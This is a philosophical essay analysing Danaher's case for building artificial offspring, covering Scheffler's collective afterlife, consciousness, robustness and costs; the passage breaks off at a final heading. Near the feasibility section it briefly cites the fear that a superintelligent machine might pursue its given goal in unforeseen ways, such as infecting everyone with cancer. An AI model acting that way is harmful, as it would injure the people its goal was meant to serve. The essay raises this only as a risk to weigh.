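# John Danaher's argument for creating artificial offspring

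## Scheffler's claim that our lives depend on people who come after us

In *Why We Should Create Artificial Offspring* (2018), John Danaher argues that people alive today could lead more meaningful lives if humanity began building artificial offspring, which are manufactured beings that share our ways of thinking and valuing but lack many of our biological weaknesses. Such beings might arrive only after today's people have died, so Danaher needs a reason to think that what happens after our deaths affects how meaningful our lives are now. He takes this reason from the moral philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose lectures *The Afterlife* (2012) became the core of the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013).

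The afterlife in Scheffler's title is what he calls the collective afterlife, the lives that others will go on living in this world after we die. He does not believe that anyone survives death, and he speaks mainly to people who agree. His dependency thesis is that the value and meaning of our present lives depend on there being a collective afterlife.

### Doomsday and infertility

Suppose you know that you will live a normal life span, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that we would be dismayed and lose motivation. He thinks we would see weaker reasons for many of the things we do, care less about how they went, and begin to doubt that they were worth doing. He expects that few people would dismiss the collision because they will not be around to see it. Few would decide whether it is bad on balance by weighing the lost joy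 and friendship against the cruelty and pain that would also end.

Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away and is meant to spare many people over a long time, so a researcher who knew about the asteroid would have little reason to continue. The same goes for much other science, political activism and large building projects. He is less sure about novels and scholarship, and he doubts that people would be as keen to have children who would die within a month of their parents. He grants that nobody pursues a goal they know to be out of reach, so one could object that his observation isn't deep. But he is struck that the same researchers happily work towards a cure they expect to arrive after their own deaths, when the deaths of everyone else would make the project pointless to them.

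The asteroid also kills your family and friends, though, and that horror might account for the whole reaction. So Scheffler turns to the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody need die early, and everyone you love can reach old age. The only people missing are ones who do not exist yet. If this prospect would still drain our lives of purpose, concern for particular individuals cannot be the explanation. (The separation is not perfectly clean: nations, religions and crafts that people care about would die out too, as he admits.)

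James imagines an apathetic world where even sex and food lose their appeal. Scheffler needs to suppose only that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become less emotionally invested in them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, and he openly stipulates it.

Scheffler uses the two cases to describe how we value things. An event we will never witness can dismay us, so we must value more than our own experiences. We also want the things we value to last even after we have stopped enjoying them, which he calls the conservative side of valuing. Our concern extends to strangers as well. We do not treat it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, but we would if no new people were going to replace them. He concludes that, in this one respect, the existence of people we will never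 know matters more to us than our own survival.

Danaher describes this concern for strangers as altruistic, but Scheffler warns against reading hidden altruism into the cases. He thinks they reveal how much we depend on other people. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who comment on the lectures in the same book, go further. According to Mark Johnston's review *Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?* (2014), they think the cases give each of us a self-regarding reason to want humanity to continue, because we would break down emotionally otherwise. This selfish reading doesn't weaken Danaher's argument, because he wants a reason that appeals to people's interest in their own lives.

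Johnston also doubts the ranking, on which the collective afterlife matters more to us than our families. We couldn't value anything without the Big Bang, but it would be odd to say that the Big Bang matters more to us than our families. Scheffler had answered a version of this objection about oxygen by saying that we care about the survival of humanity in its own right, but not about oxygen. Johnston tries to construct a fairer test, in which saving everyone you care about means that humanity ends some time after them, and admits that he does not know how he would choose. But the dependency thesis doesn't need the ranking. It needs the collective afterlife to matter a great deal, which is compatible with our families mattering more.

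Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever in an infertile world, and Scheffler thinks friendship would probably keep much of its importance. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, takes Scheffler and his critics to disagree largely about how many of our projects would keep their value, and how much of it they would keep.

### How people react to the prospect of extinction

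All of this depends on guesses about what "we" would feel, and by "we" Scheffler means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes. Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the "Afterlife"* that how many people share them is an empirical question. The closest studies measure how bad people think extinction would be, not whether the prospect would discourage them.

Most people think human extinction would be bad. In the two American samples and one Chinese sample of *Lay Beliefs about the Badness, Likelihood, and Importance of Human Extinction*, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants called extinction within the next hundred years a bad outcome, and between 6 and 10 per cent called it good. The rest, from a fifth to just over a quarter, called it neither, and Scheffler may not be speaking for them.

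Stefan Schubert and colleagues came closer to Scheffler's interest in future people with *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). According to the British Psychological Society, they gave 1,251 members of the British public five variations on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. One group ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked which of the two steps down was larger. If the loss of all later generations mattered to people as much as Scheffler supposes, this group should have chosen the step from 80 to 100 per cent, but most did not. Schubert and colleagues suspected that participants were neglecting the long-term consequences.

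This counts only slightly against the conjecture, because the catastrophe kills billions of living people and those deaths may overshadow everything else. Scheffler moved from the asteroid scenario to the infertility scenario for this reason.

Religious belief probably matters too. In research described by PsyPost, the psychologist Uri Lifshin reasoned that people who believe in an immortal soul should find a scientific forecast of the end of the world less threatening, because they expect to live on anyway. Scheffler's decision to limit his claim to people without that expectation therefore seems sensible, though it means the claim covers fewer people.

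### Losing heart and losing value

Suppose the conjecture is right and people in the infertile world do lose heart. It does not follow that their lives are worth less. Scheffler separates the two claims. His attitudinal thesis is psychological: if we stopped believing in a collective afterlife, many things would come to matter less to us. His evaluative thesis is that those things are in fact valuable only if there is a collective afterlife, whatever we believe. (He adds a justificatory thesis, on which we have good reason to care about them only if there is one.)

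To move from a claim about psychology to one about value, he imagines a drug that would make us falsely believe that humanity had a future. Before swallowing it, we would not think the drug was about to make our work worthwhile again. And if an all-powerful being offered us either the drug or a real future for humanity, we would not think the two offers equally good. So we seem to think that value depends on humanity actually having a future.

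The drug case shows only what we seem to think. Scheffler says that we might all be making a mistake, and that our activities might stay just as valuable on the eve of extinction. He finds this hard to believe about cancer research, but he is undecided about a historian who loses faith in a planned study of Bulgarian military history.

An argument for action needs the claim about value. If we had only the attitudinal thesis, a government could keep people's spirits up by hiding the asteroid or handing out the drug, without building anything. Danaher says his argument would also work with a version about belief, because it concerns the confidence we can reasonably have in our successors. But he prefers the version on which the collective afterlife must actually exist, since reasonable confidence has to match the real probabilities. That seems right, though it means he is relying on the part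 of Scheffler's case with weaker support.

How wide the gap is between losing heart and losing value depends on what makes a life meaningful, and Danaher sorts the theories into three families:

- On **subjective** theories, meaning depends on the person's own states of mind, such as satisfied desires or conscious pleasure. Someone who loses heart has then lost some meaning already, though the drug also starts to look like a cure.
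- **Objective** theories require something that does not depend on the person's state of mind, such as doing moral good, making a discovery or producing great art.
- **Hybrid** theories ask for both, so that a meaningful life is one in which a person finds fulfilment in something worth doing.

According to Danaher, the more of the relevant conditions a life satisfies, the more meaning it has. He reads Scheffler as a hybrid theorist, because the fulfilment is ours but the collective afterlife that supports it has to be real.

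### Is life a Ponzi scheme?

Humanity will end at some point, and this hardly bothers anyone. Scheffler recalls the nine-year-old Alvy Singer in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks we need humanity to last for a healthy, indefinitely long period after us, but don't need it to last forever. He offers no firm reason for this, but guesses that we do not know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

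Johnston doubts that Scheffler's position is stable. He observes that survival alone is not enough, because a future of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or of humans kept as fodder for aliens, might demoralise us as much as no future at all. This suggests the stronger claim that our lives can have value only if some later lives have value too. On that claim, the last generation's lives lack value because it has no successors. The generation before it then has no valuable successors, so its lives lack value as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first humans. Human life would then resemble a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money and collapses when new investors stop coming.

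Johnston rejects the stronger claim and is unsure whether Scheffler would accept it. He also thinks that ordinary joy refutes the weaker one, because eating, talking with friends, making love and listening to music are good regardless of what happens later.

The backward reasoning works only if a generation without valuable successors loses everything. Scheffler can be read this way when he says that the idea of things mattering depends on humanity having a future, but his two cases support the milder claim that many things would matter less. Antti Kauppinen (2014) bases a reply on this milder claim in *Flourishing and Finitude*. He argues that we need a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to later people, but that they don't have to flourish for us to have it. A cure for cancer is worth finding even if the people it saves have rather poor lives in other ways.

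Kauppinen adds that every activity has a "meaning horizon", a number of generations beyond which further ones add nothing to its meaning. If cancer research is just as worthwhile when 100 generations will benefit as when 101 will, then the end of the world after the 101st does not make it less worthwhile. He says he would be just as committed to what he does if he learned that humanity would end in 3,000 years. On his account, the last generation fares badly, with little beyond present pleasures and each other's company. The one before it does somewhat better because it can still help its children, and the end makes no difference to generations that live early enough.

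Kauppinen also has a case meant to show that survival is not sufficient. In his "Reset Event", a natural disaster wipes out every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies. Friendly animals raise them, and their descendants build a new civilisation that has no link to ours but may flourish. Kauppinen thinks this would demoralise us about as much as doomsday would.

Both ideas bear on Danaher's argument, though Kauppinen was not writing about machines. The Reset Event suggests that shared genes matter little and that taking up our work matters a lot, which is encouraging for Danaher's case for artificial offspring. The meaning horizon is less encouraging. Sturdier successors might outlast our biological descendants by a million years, but those years would add no meaning to our lives if they all fell beyond the horizon.

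Thaddeus Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that our attachment to humanity's future explains our concern about humanity's end better than our contribution to that future does. If he is right, it would matter for Danaher's proposal whether people could become attached to artificial offspring, as well as whether those offspring would continue our projects.

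### Robots as nurses, and successors who are not human

Scheffler brings up robots in his lectures when he answers a cynical explanation of the infertility case. On that explanation, people would dread such a world only because nobody would be left to look after the last generation in old age. Scheffler supposes that well-programmed robots could provide this care. He finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they face their own deaths.

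In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby asks how different from humans our successors could be and still console us. She notes that Scheffler does not think caregiver robots would suffice. But the robots in his example only provide care. He introduces them to remove a practical worry and gives them no values or projects, so the example leaves open whether a machine that had both could be part of a collective afterlife.

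A footnote on the same page comes much closer to that. Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman persons emerging on earth just as humans are about to disappear. He allows that such persons might provide "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. But he doubts that we would find this as good as the survival of our own species, partly because he doubts that we could see ourselves as having a place in their future. Danaher therefore cannot claim Scheffler's support here. Still, unlike the species in the footnote, which appears suddenly, artificial offspring would have a history that began with us.

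Danaher had already departed from Scheffler on this point before he wrote about artificial offspring. In a 2014 commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he defined the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings", after one's death, in conditions roughly equivalent to ours. He noted that the phrase was his own addition and that Scheffler writes of human beings. He thought these beings need not belong to our species, as long as they had similar properties of personhood and similar goals and aspirations. He did not argue for the change or mention robots. Most of his critical discussion concerned Johnston's objection. There he agreed with Kauppinen that the value of one generation's lives depends only partly on the next, so humanity's end does less damage to the value of lives in earlier generations. Danaher repeated the definition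 almost unchanged in his later paper, but also allowed for beings who live somewhere other than the earth.

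## Danaher's argument, and whether machines could stand in for future people

Danaher announced *Why We Should Create Artificial Offspring* on his blog in June 2017. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published it online that year and in print in August 2018. In a notice for a podcast interview about the paper, Danaher called it "an extended thought experiment". It has drawn few replies (his university's page for it lists six citations), so most of the relevant criticisms come from philosophers writing about other topics.

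The paper opens with an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which Data, an android officer, builds himself a daughter called Lal and becomes attached to her. Viewers are meant to find this touching because Data is trying to be more human. Danaher thinks we should follow Data's example and build artificial offspring of our own.

### The five steps

His argument runs as follows:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our present lives.
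2. We have reason to pursue projects that are likelier to sustain whatever gives our lives value and meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more probable.
4. Artificial offspring are likelier than biological offspring to secure a collective afterlife of the sort that sustains meaning.
5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

Step 1 is Scheffler's dependency thesis, with human-like beings in place of human ones. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and the conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4. Danaher regards step 4 as the crux and divides it into the claims that artificial offspring are a credible route to a collective afterlife and that they may be a better route than children.

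The conclusion follows from a weaker premise than step 4. Suppose, for illustration, that the biological route has an 80 per cent chance of success and the artificial route 30 per cent, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.2 × 0.7), or 86 per cent. The worse route still helps as a backup, and Danaher allows that humanity could follow both at once. Someone who thinks children are more likely to succeed could therefore accept step 5, provided that the machines would count as a collective afterlife and that building them does not lower humanity's own chances.

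Danaher bases his argument only on what the project does for people alive now. He agrees that the fate of later generations matters, but says of his own argument, "It matters because of how it affects us." This is odd, because the people in Scheffler's cases care about their successors and not just about their own peace of mind. A society that built machines only to feel better about itself might not care about them enough to be consoled.

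Danaher also denies that he has found an all-things-considered reason, meaning a verdict on what we ought to do after weighing everything. Competing moral obligations could outweigh the gain in meaning. His conclusion is therefore easier to defend but more modest than his title, since we often have some reason to do things we should not do.

### What counts as artificial offspring

Danaher calls a thing artificial if human skill shaped it from raw materials according to some plan. The human contribution can be indirect, so Lal counts even though an android built her. Cows are a borderline case because people have bred them selectively for thousands of years, and children conceived by IVF may be one too. Danaher builds his argument around clear cases like Data.

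Danaher's "offspring" need not be children and can arrive fully formed, with no parents or special bond with their makers. They must perceive the world and interact with it much as humans do. They must also share something like our framework of values, which means caring about similar issues and being willing to pursue similar plans. Danaher leaves open how many values have to overlap. He considers Data a good example only with his "emotion chip" installed, since a being without emotions might not value things in our way.

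Artificial offspring differ from us mainly in lacking many of our biological frailties. They should be well protected from disease and infirmity, though they need not be immortal.

Danaher says in a footnote that he does not assume artificial offspring would be superintelligent, and he thinks it very important that they are not. He argues that their abilities should be "within or slightly beyond the normal human range", because much more capable beings might stop caring about our projects.

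### Do shared traits suffice?

Danaher argues only briefly that artificial offspring could form a collective afterlife, because he thinks it nearly follows from the definitions. Scheffler's account requires future lives roughly equivalent to ours, and artificial offspring are by definition beings who would lead such lives. The remaining disputes are whether rough equivalence is enough without shared biology and whether anyone could build such beings.

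Danaher infers from the infertility case that being the genetic parents of future generations is not what matters to us, because we despair at their absence even though they include nobody we know. He thinks we care instead about their phenotype, meaning the traits they display rather than the genes they carry. The traits he has in mind are similar ways of thinking and valuing, and a willingness to preserve and build on our knowledge, art and traditions. He calls the rival suggestion that they must belong to our species implausible.

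The infertility case supports only part of this. The missing people would have been strangers, but they would have shared both our biology and our ways of valuing, so we cannot tell from the case which of these we would miss. Kauppinen's Reset Event, in which animals raise a few surviving babies who know nothing of us, suggests that a shared species is not enough, though it could still be necessary. To find out whether it is, we need a case with shared values but no shared species.

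Danaher argues that machines could stand in for future people when he replies to the worry that human vulnerability is essential to what we value. He points out that robots would still be vulnerable to accidents, attacks and power failures. He then adapts Scheffler's doomsday case by asking us to suppose that the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, with many of our hopes and aspirations, and that a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after we die. He expects this to cause about as much despair as the original case, and concludes that we can be as invested in artificial successors as in human ones.

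Many readers probably would be dismayed, but this doesn't show that robots are as good as future people, because in the rerun the robots are all that will be left of us. Similarly, a family that has lost its house and lives in a tent will be very upset to lose the tent, even if the house was better. The rerun also brings back the problem that led Scheffler to the infertility case, since some of the horror may be about the violent deaths of the individual robots.

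A fairer test would start in the infertile world, where people have already lost heart, and measure how much of their despair lifts when they learn that engineers will soon be able to build artificial offspring. The robots would be as good as children in this respect if all of the despair lifted, and no collective afterlife at all if none of it did. Scheffler's remark that a new nonhuman species might offer "some consolation" suggests an answer in between, which seems the most plausible guess. Researchers could survey people on this question, much as Schubert and colleagues did with extinction.

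The answer probably also depends on what a person does for a living. A mathematician in the infertile world might be greatly relieved by the arrival of artificial offspring. But it would not make the work of Scheffler's cancer researcher worthwhile again, because artificial offspring don't get cancer. The same goes for most of medicine and farming. These successors appeal to Danaher because they are sturdy, but for the same reason they would have no use for much of what we do.

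### Bodies and values

An anonymous reviewer of Danaher's paper raised a related objection based on embodied cognition, the theory that our bodies shape how we understand and think about the world. If the theory is right, beings without our biology may not come to share our values at all.

Danaher replies that we could give robots bodies that interact with the world much as ours do, which might be enough for them to have a broadly similar outlook. He also thinks the projects he cares about most (knowledge, art and the relief of suffering) have little to do with biology, and that people take them up only once their basic needs are met. If the robots would still lack something, he says, we should weigh that against what they could achieve that we can't.

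The second reply works better for knowledge than for the rest. Much art is about love, ageing and death. Danaher suggests later in the paper that artificial offspring might have a warning system instead of raw pain. They could still know that pain is bad for others, but it is less clear that they would care about relieving it as we do. The third reply allows for the match being partial, but step 1 depends on the match.

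Some newer evidence for his view comes from systems without bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça, who have their own proposal for artificial successors, cite a study in which Mei and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot a personality inventory and standard tests of trust, fairness, risk aversion and cooperation. ChatGPT-4's results were close to those of randomly sampled people from many countries. So a machine can pick up human-like patterns of choice without a human-like life. These results don't show that it values anything, which probably depends on whether it is conscious.

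### Consciousness

Danaher accepts that sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, is probably valuable for future generations to have. Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, suggests that little would be worth having without it. He was commenting on Lavazza and Vilaça and does not discuss Danaher. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did, even if we finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also doubts that there would be much value in a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, kept advancing science, morality and culture with no conscious observers.

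The doubt also applies to Danaher's argument, because he wants successors who continue valuable projects. If music is valuable mainly because people enjoy hearing it, machines that compose without hearing anything have not kept music going, though mathematics may be different. Lavazza and Vilaça, replying to another commentator, say that successors without sentience could still be useful, for instance by working out how to make machines conscious. In that case, the successors' value depends on consciousness eventually arising.

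It matters a lot whether artificial offspring would have phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Danaher says that artificial sentience is neither conceptually nor technologically impossible. His main reply, however, is that we can only infer anyone else's experiences from their behaviour or by analogy with our own case. If we accept such inferences about our children, we should accept them about robots that behave the same way. Danaher thinks we should worry about unconscious robots no more than we worry that all future humans will be "zombies", the philosophical term for imaginary beings that act exactly like people but experience nothing.

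Danaher developed this into a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), he argues that if a robot consistently behaves much like a being that has moral status, we should grant the robot the same status. He accepts that inner experience may be what ultimately matters, but claims that behaviour, in a broad sense that includes observable brain activity, is sufficient evidence of it. He says that if you learned your spouse of twenty years was an alien with a silicon-based biology, it would be cruel to stop treating them as someone who matters. He also thinks we can unmask a deceptive robot only by observing more of its behaviour, just as you would find out whether a friend was faking a limp by watching what they do the next day.

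Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, attacks this theory, though not the paper on offspring. He agrees that we infer minds from behaviour, but argues that we do so by inference to the best explanation, which draws on more than the behaviour itself. When a dog yelps and shrinks from a kick, the best explanation is that it feels pain, partly because it has nerves and a brain like ours and shares our evolutionary ancestry. When a robot dog does the same, the better explanation is that someone designed it to yelp. Smids allows that behaviour is enough to infer minds in humans. If he is right, Danaher's comparison between robots and our own children fails, because shared biology supports only the inference about the children.

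The robot dog is easy to dismiss because yelping is simple to fake. It would be harder to dismiss a machine that did decades of original work, formed friendships and changed its mind about what it wanted. Still, Smids seems right in general that we have no good reason to ignore what we know about how robots come to exist.

Ethical behaviourism is also harder to apply to successors, because evidence that is good enough to justify treating a robot decently may not be good enough to justify relying on robots as our collective afterlife. Treating a robot decently is sensible even if we are unsure whether it can suffer, since we often lose little by being wrong. But if we rely on robots to be our collective afterlife and they turn out to feel nothing, we could lose the whole value of the future.

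Recent work on AI consciousness mostly goes against Danaher's parity claim, even when it shares his starting point. Li (2025), in *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness*, comes closest to his view. Li argues that a machine we could not tell apart from a human would challenge the consistency of how we attribute consciousness, because we attribute it to each other largely or entirely from behaviour and interaction.

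Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, reject parity. They think that if sophisticated aliens landed, we should assume by default that the aliens were conscious, since otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to have experiences. They withhold this assumption from what they call consciousness mimics. A toy says "hello" because children take the word as a greeting, and it doesn't intend to greet anyone. Language models are far more complex, but they too produce human-like text largely because their developers trained them to match human text for human readers. In such cases the behaviour no longer supports the inference to a mind, though, as Schwitzgebel and Pober say, it doesn't follow that there is no mind.

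On this view, Danaher's example of a silicon spouse tests the wrong thing. It shows that being made of unfamiliar material need not matter, but a spouse that a company had manufactured to seem loving would be a much harder case.

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend inferring consciousness from behaviour, and like Danaher they are unmoved by zombies. But they set the inference out with Bayes' rule, which shows why the same behaviour can count for different amounts:

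P(C|B) = P(B|C) × P(C) / P(B)

P(C) is how likely we thought consciousness was before seeing the behaviour B, P(B|C) is how likely a conscious system is to behave that way, and P(B) is how likely the behaviour is overall. They put P(C) at effectively 1 for other humans, so we ask for hardly any evidence. They think P(C) should be low for language models, because these systems are physically so unlike us and we know of no conscious machine.

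Mimicry makes this worse. Suppose we start by giving a machine a 1 per cent chance of being conscious. If it then behaves in a way that is fifty times more likely for a conscious machine than for an unconscious one, the chance rises to about a third. But if its builders trained it to imitate us, an unconscious machine might behave that way almost as often as a conscious one, so the chance barely rises.

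Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, are more pessimistic. They review the standard answers to the problem of other minds and conclude that, even if these work for humans and some animals, they are unlikely to establish whether today's AI systems or their near descendants are conscious. They note that if we learned a hidden puppeteer was producing other people's behaviour, its similarity to ours would stop being evidence that they have minds. They do not extend the argument to radically different machines, which artificial offspring might be.

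Current systems' statements about themselves do not help Danaher's argument much either. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several openly available models do not describe themselves as sentient, and finds no sign that they are being untruthful. By Danaher's standard this counts against them, though developers can train a model either to claim or to deny feelings.

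This shows that Danaher's reply is too quick, though not that artificial offspring would be unconscious. It also leaves anyone who wants to build them with an awkward choice. The obvious way to give a machine human values is to train it on what humans have said and done, but that kind of training makes its behaviour poor evidence of an inner life. Schwitzgebel and Pober say their argument would not apply to systems that learned mainly by interacting with the world directly. The behaviour of such systems might be better evidence of an inner life, but there would be less reason to expect them to care about what we care about.

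### Feasibility, and staying near the human range

The last objection is that artificial offspring are too far off to make a difference to our lives. Danaher answered in 2017 that AI and robotics were advancing quickly. He added that nobody alive needs to see the result, as long as humanity commits to the project and is likely to succeed.

Recent progress in AI supports the first answer. In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Palminteri and Wu note that language models have also passed law school exams and convinced people in conversation that they were human. These results make it harder to insist that machines will never match human intellectual work, although nobody has built a machine that can do such work and also has a body and attachments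 like Data's.

In his footnote, Danaher wanted successors slightly above the human range at most, but AI is already well past that in some fields. Schwitzgebel and Pober observe that AI far exceeds people at chess and multiplication but still does worse at walking over uneven ground. Engineers therefore couldn't set such a machine's overall ability at a single level just above ours. They could hold it back in every field where it excels, but then it would lose some of the scientific insight that Danaher hopes for.

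Danaher wanted the limit on ability only because very capable beings might stop caring about our projects, so it would matter less if we could be confident about their values. But that confidence would be hard to get. Erler describes the standard fear that a superintelligent machine might pursue a goal we had given it in a way we had not foreseen, such as infecting everyone with cancer to find a cure sooner. The limit in Danaher's argument therefore has to make up for doubts about values. It would have to last as long as the successors did, and after the first generation the artificial offspring themselves might be the ones enforcing it.

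## Whether artificial offspring would be better than children, and at what risk

Step 4 of the argument is that artificial offspring are more likely than children to secure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning. Danaher expects readers to ask why they should care about machines when children already provide such an afterlife, so he tries to show that machines would provide it better.

### Knowledge, art and moral aims

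Danaher starts from Thaddeus Metz's view that lives gain great meaning from pursuing the good, the true and the beautiful. Artificial offspring could have better minds than ours and reach deeper scientific insights. They could also work without tiring, lose focus less often and suffer less from weakness of will. He concludes that we could be more hopeful about our moral, intellectual and artistic projects if such beings took them over.

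Scheffler mostly discusses preserving what we value, which leaves open why progress should matter. Knutzen offers an answer in *Unfinished Business* (2023), though he discusses neither Danaher nor machines. He argues that extinction would be bad partly because humanity would leave important projects incomplete. His main example is science, which has a goal (the systematic understanding of nature) that we can get closer to. Art has no such goal, so people can continue it but not complete it. He compares science to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the win although they die long before the finish.

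Knutzen's view helps Danaher if machines can join humanity's effort to complete science, because better scientists would make success more likely. But Knutzen's reason for keeping humanity going no longer applies once science is complete, and better scientists would complete it sooner. His view therefore doesn't support Danaher's further hope for successors who last indefinitely. Knutzen also thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about our own contribution to humanity's achievements, which is in tension with an argument about what our successors do for us.

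Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, criticises Knutzen, again without discussing Danaher. He takes Susan Wolf's account of a meaningful life, on which a person must care about a worthwhile project and actively engage in it, and applies it to humanity as a whole. On this account, humanity would still have reasons to survive after completing science. People can always make more art, and even a society that has outlawed slavery has to keep enforcing the ban. A humanity that had never attempted anything worthwhile would also have a reason to survive, because it could still begin. Speed has no value in itself. Masny thinks a future in which billions of people complete science in fifty years is about as meaningful as one in which they take five thousand, if their engagement is equal.

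Masny's account would give artificial offspring worthwhile things to do for as long as they lasted. It gives less support to the claim that they would be better than children, because engagement matters on his account as well as results. A machine that solved in an afternoon what would have occupied thousands of people for a century might leave the future with less meaning of this kind. Both accounts concern the meaning of humanity's history, whereas Danaher needs an effect on individual lives today. Knutzen's relay race provides such an effect for people who take part in science, but most people don't.

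Danaher's own earlier work raises another difficulty. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), he asked what people would do with their lives if machines took their jobs. Hauskeller (2017) explains in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life* that Danaher feared machines would become so good at science and at solving moral problems that human effort would stop making a difference. People would still have art, games and hobbies, but he thought this a poorer life, and proposed that humans merge with their technology to avoid it. Artificial offspring who were much better than us at science could also make human effort stop making a difference for anyone living alongside them.

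Danaher could answer that artificial offspring may arrive only after we die, but a young scientist who expects far better scientists in fifty years might already wonder which problems are worth starting on. Hauskeller is less worried about being surpassed. He thinks a reader's life gains meaning from a wonderful book that someone else wrote, and that we could enjoy the achievements of machines in the same way. This seems right for some people, but probably not for those who wanted to make the discoveries themselves.

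### Robustness and life beyond Earth

The sun will eventually destroy the earth, and humans are badly equipped to leave. We need food, water, oxygen and a narrow range of climates, radiation harms us, and our lives are too short for long voyages. Danaher thinks artificial offspring would be free of most of these limits and could carry on the human project in other solar systems. He draws on Dan Weijers, who argues that scientific progress gives us some hope that our actions could have everlasting effects. The universe may end too, but Danaher replies that cosmology is unfinished and that his argument requires only that artificial offspring outlast us.

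This ground fits step 4 best, but the death of the sun is probably too distant to fall within Kauppinen's meaning horizon. It would matter more if machines could survive a pandemic or a nuclear war in the next few centuries. They might, since human diseases could not infect them. But even if each machine were sturdy, the population could still be fragile. Artificial offspring would need electricity, spare parts and factories, and if most of them shared one design, a single fault could disable them all.

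Danaher adds an argument for people who doubt that it matters whether humanity lasts. Philosophers disagree about whether finitude, the fact that we and our works come to an end, makes life less meaningful. He suggests that even someone fairly sure it does not should hedge against being wrong. Danaher accepts that slight doubts do not justify expensive precautions, but says this one has no apparent downside. That claim is hard to reconcile with his later discussion of wasted money and existential risk.

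The same hedge also gives us some reason not to make our successors too secure. Scheffler argues that many of our values depend on our being vulnerable, so much so that we may be unable to imagine a human life without vulnerability, and he might be right. Danaher replies that robots would still face accidents and attacks, but this helps his case only to the extent that he gives up some of their advantage.

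### The burdens of procreation

Danaher also thinks that building artificial offspring would avoid some of the ethical problems of having children. Reproduction usually requires the consent of two people, and women bear most of its burdens. Children may have painful genetic disorders or parents who neglect them. Artificial offspring would not require pregnancy, and they could begin life as healthy adults.

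More controversially, Danaher appeals to David Benatar, the best-known defender of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. On Danaher's summary, Benatar holds that people who create a child are responsible for everything bad in its life but not for everything good. Benatar also holds that life contains more hunger, cold and pain than we notice, because we are used to them. Danaher does not endorse these claims, but he again suggests hedging. He points out that a machine need not feel hunger, cold or pain, and that its death, if it died at all, could be free of suffering.

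But the claim about responsibility would also apply to machines, because even a comfortable artificial life would contain some bad things. Since Benatar might be right, the safest choice would be to create nobody, but then there would be no collective afterlife. The other benefits arise only if machines replace some children, because if a couple build an android and also have a baby, someone still goes through a pregnancy.

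These points also don't directly support step 4, which is about the probability of securing an afterlife that sustains meaning. It is unjust that women bear most of the burdens of reproduction, but this doesn't make the human line less likely to survive. Danaher uses the points partly to show that nothing defeats the case for the artificial route, but they belong more naturally in a final weighing of reasons, which he says he is not attempting. His claims about knowledge and art fit step 4 better, because he holds that better afterlives continue valuable projects, but they mostly concern how good an afterlife would be if we got one. Of his four grounds, only robustness bears directly on how likely we are to get one.

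### Danaher's replies on costs

Someone who accepts that human bodies are a liability might still prefer improving them to building robots. Danaher replies that sufficiently enhanced humans would themselves be artificial offspring, since human skill would have made them what they are. He adds that enhancement is dangerous because new technology has to fit into a body that evolved in complex ways we don't fully understand, a problem that starting from scratch avoids.

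The first reply makes the conclusion less surprising, since people could then act on it through genetic engineering without building robots. The second does not account for the risk to the early models. In the *Star Trek* episode that opens the paper, Lal dies of a design fault. The argument requires the finished products to be persons. If the prototypes are persons too, experimenting on them is not obviously better than experimenting on humans.

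Danaher responds to the objection that the project would waste money by arguing that societies already waste money on social media apps and some military spending, so redirecting some of it might leave us no worse off. That would be true if the money came from those budgets, but it could equally come from medicine.

Danaher discusses two worries about inequality, that people might treat artificial offspring as inferior products and that the offspring might look down on us. He answers the first by noting that parents who use IVF or surrogacy also plan and pay for their children, and that this has not created an inferior class. He answers the second by pointing to the disability rights movement, which has persuaded many people that differences in ability do not justify unequal treatment.

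These replies concern respect, but everyone could respect humans and humans could still lose their place in society. Balistreri (2024) raises this problem in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*. He doubts that the idea that disabilities are mere differences would protect humans in a world of far more capable machines, though he is not replying to Danaher's use of it. He expects employers to prefer the machines, and thinks humans themselves might want to hand over government, medicine and research because machines would do them better. He thinks many human lives might then no longer be satisfying, even with enhancement.

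### How much risk would be worth taking

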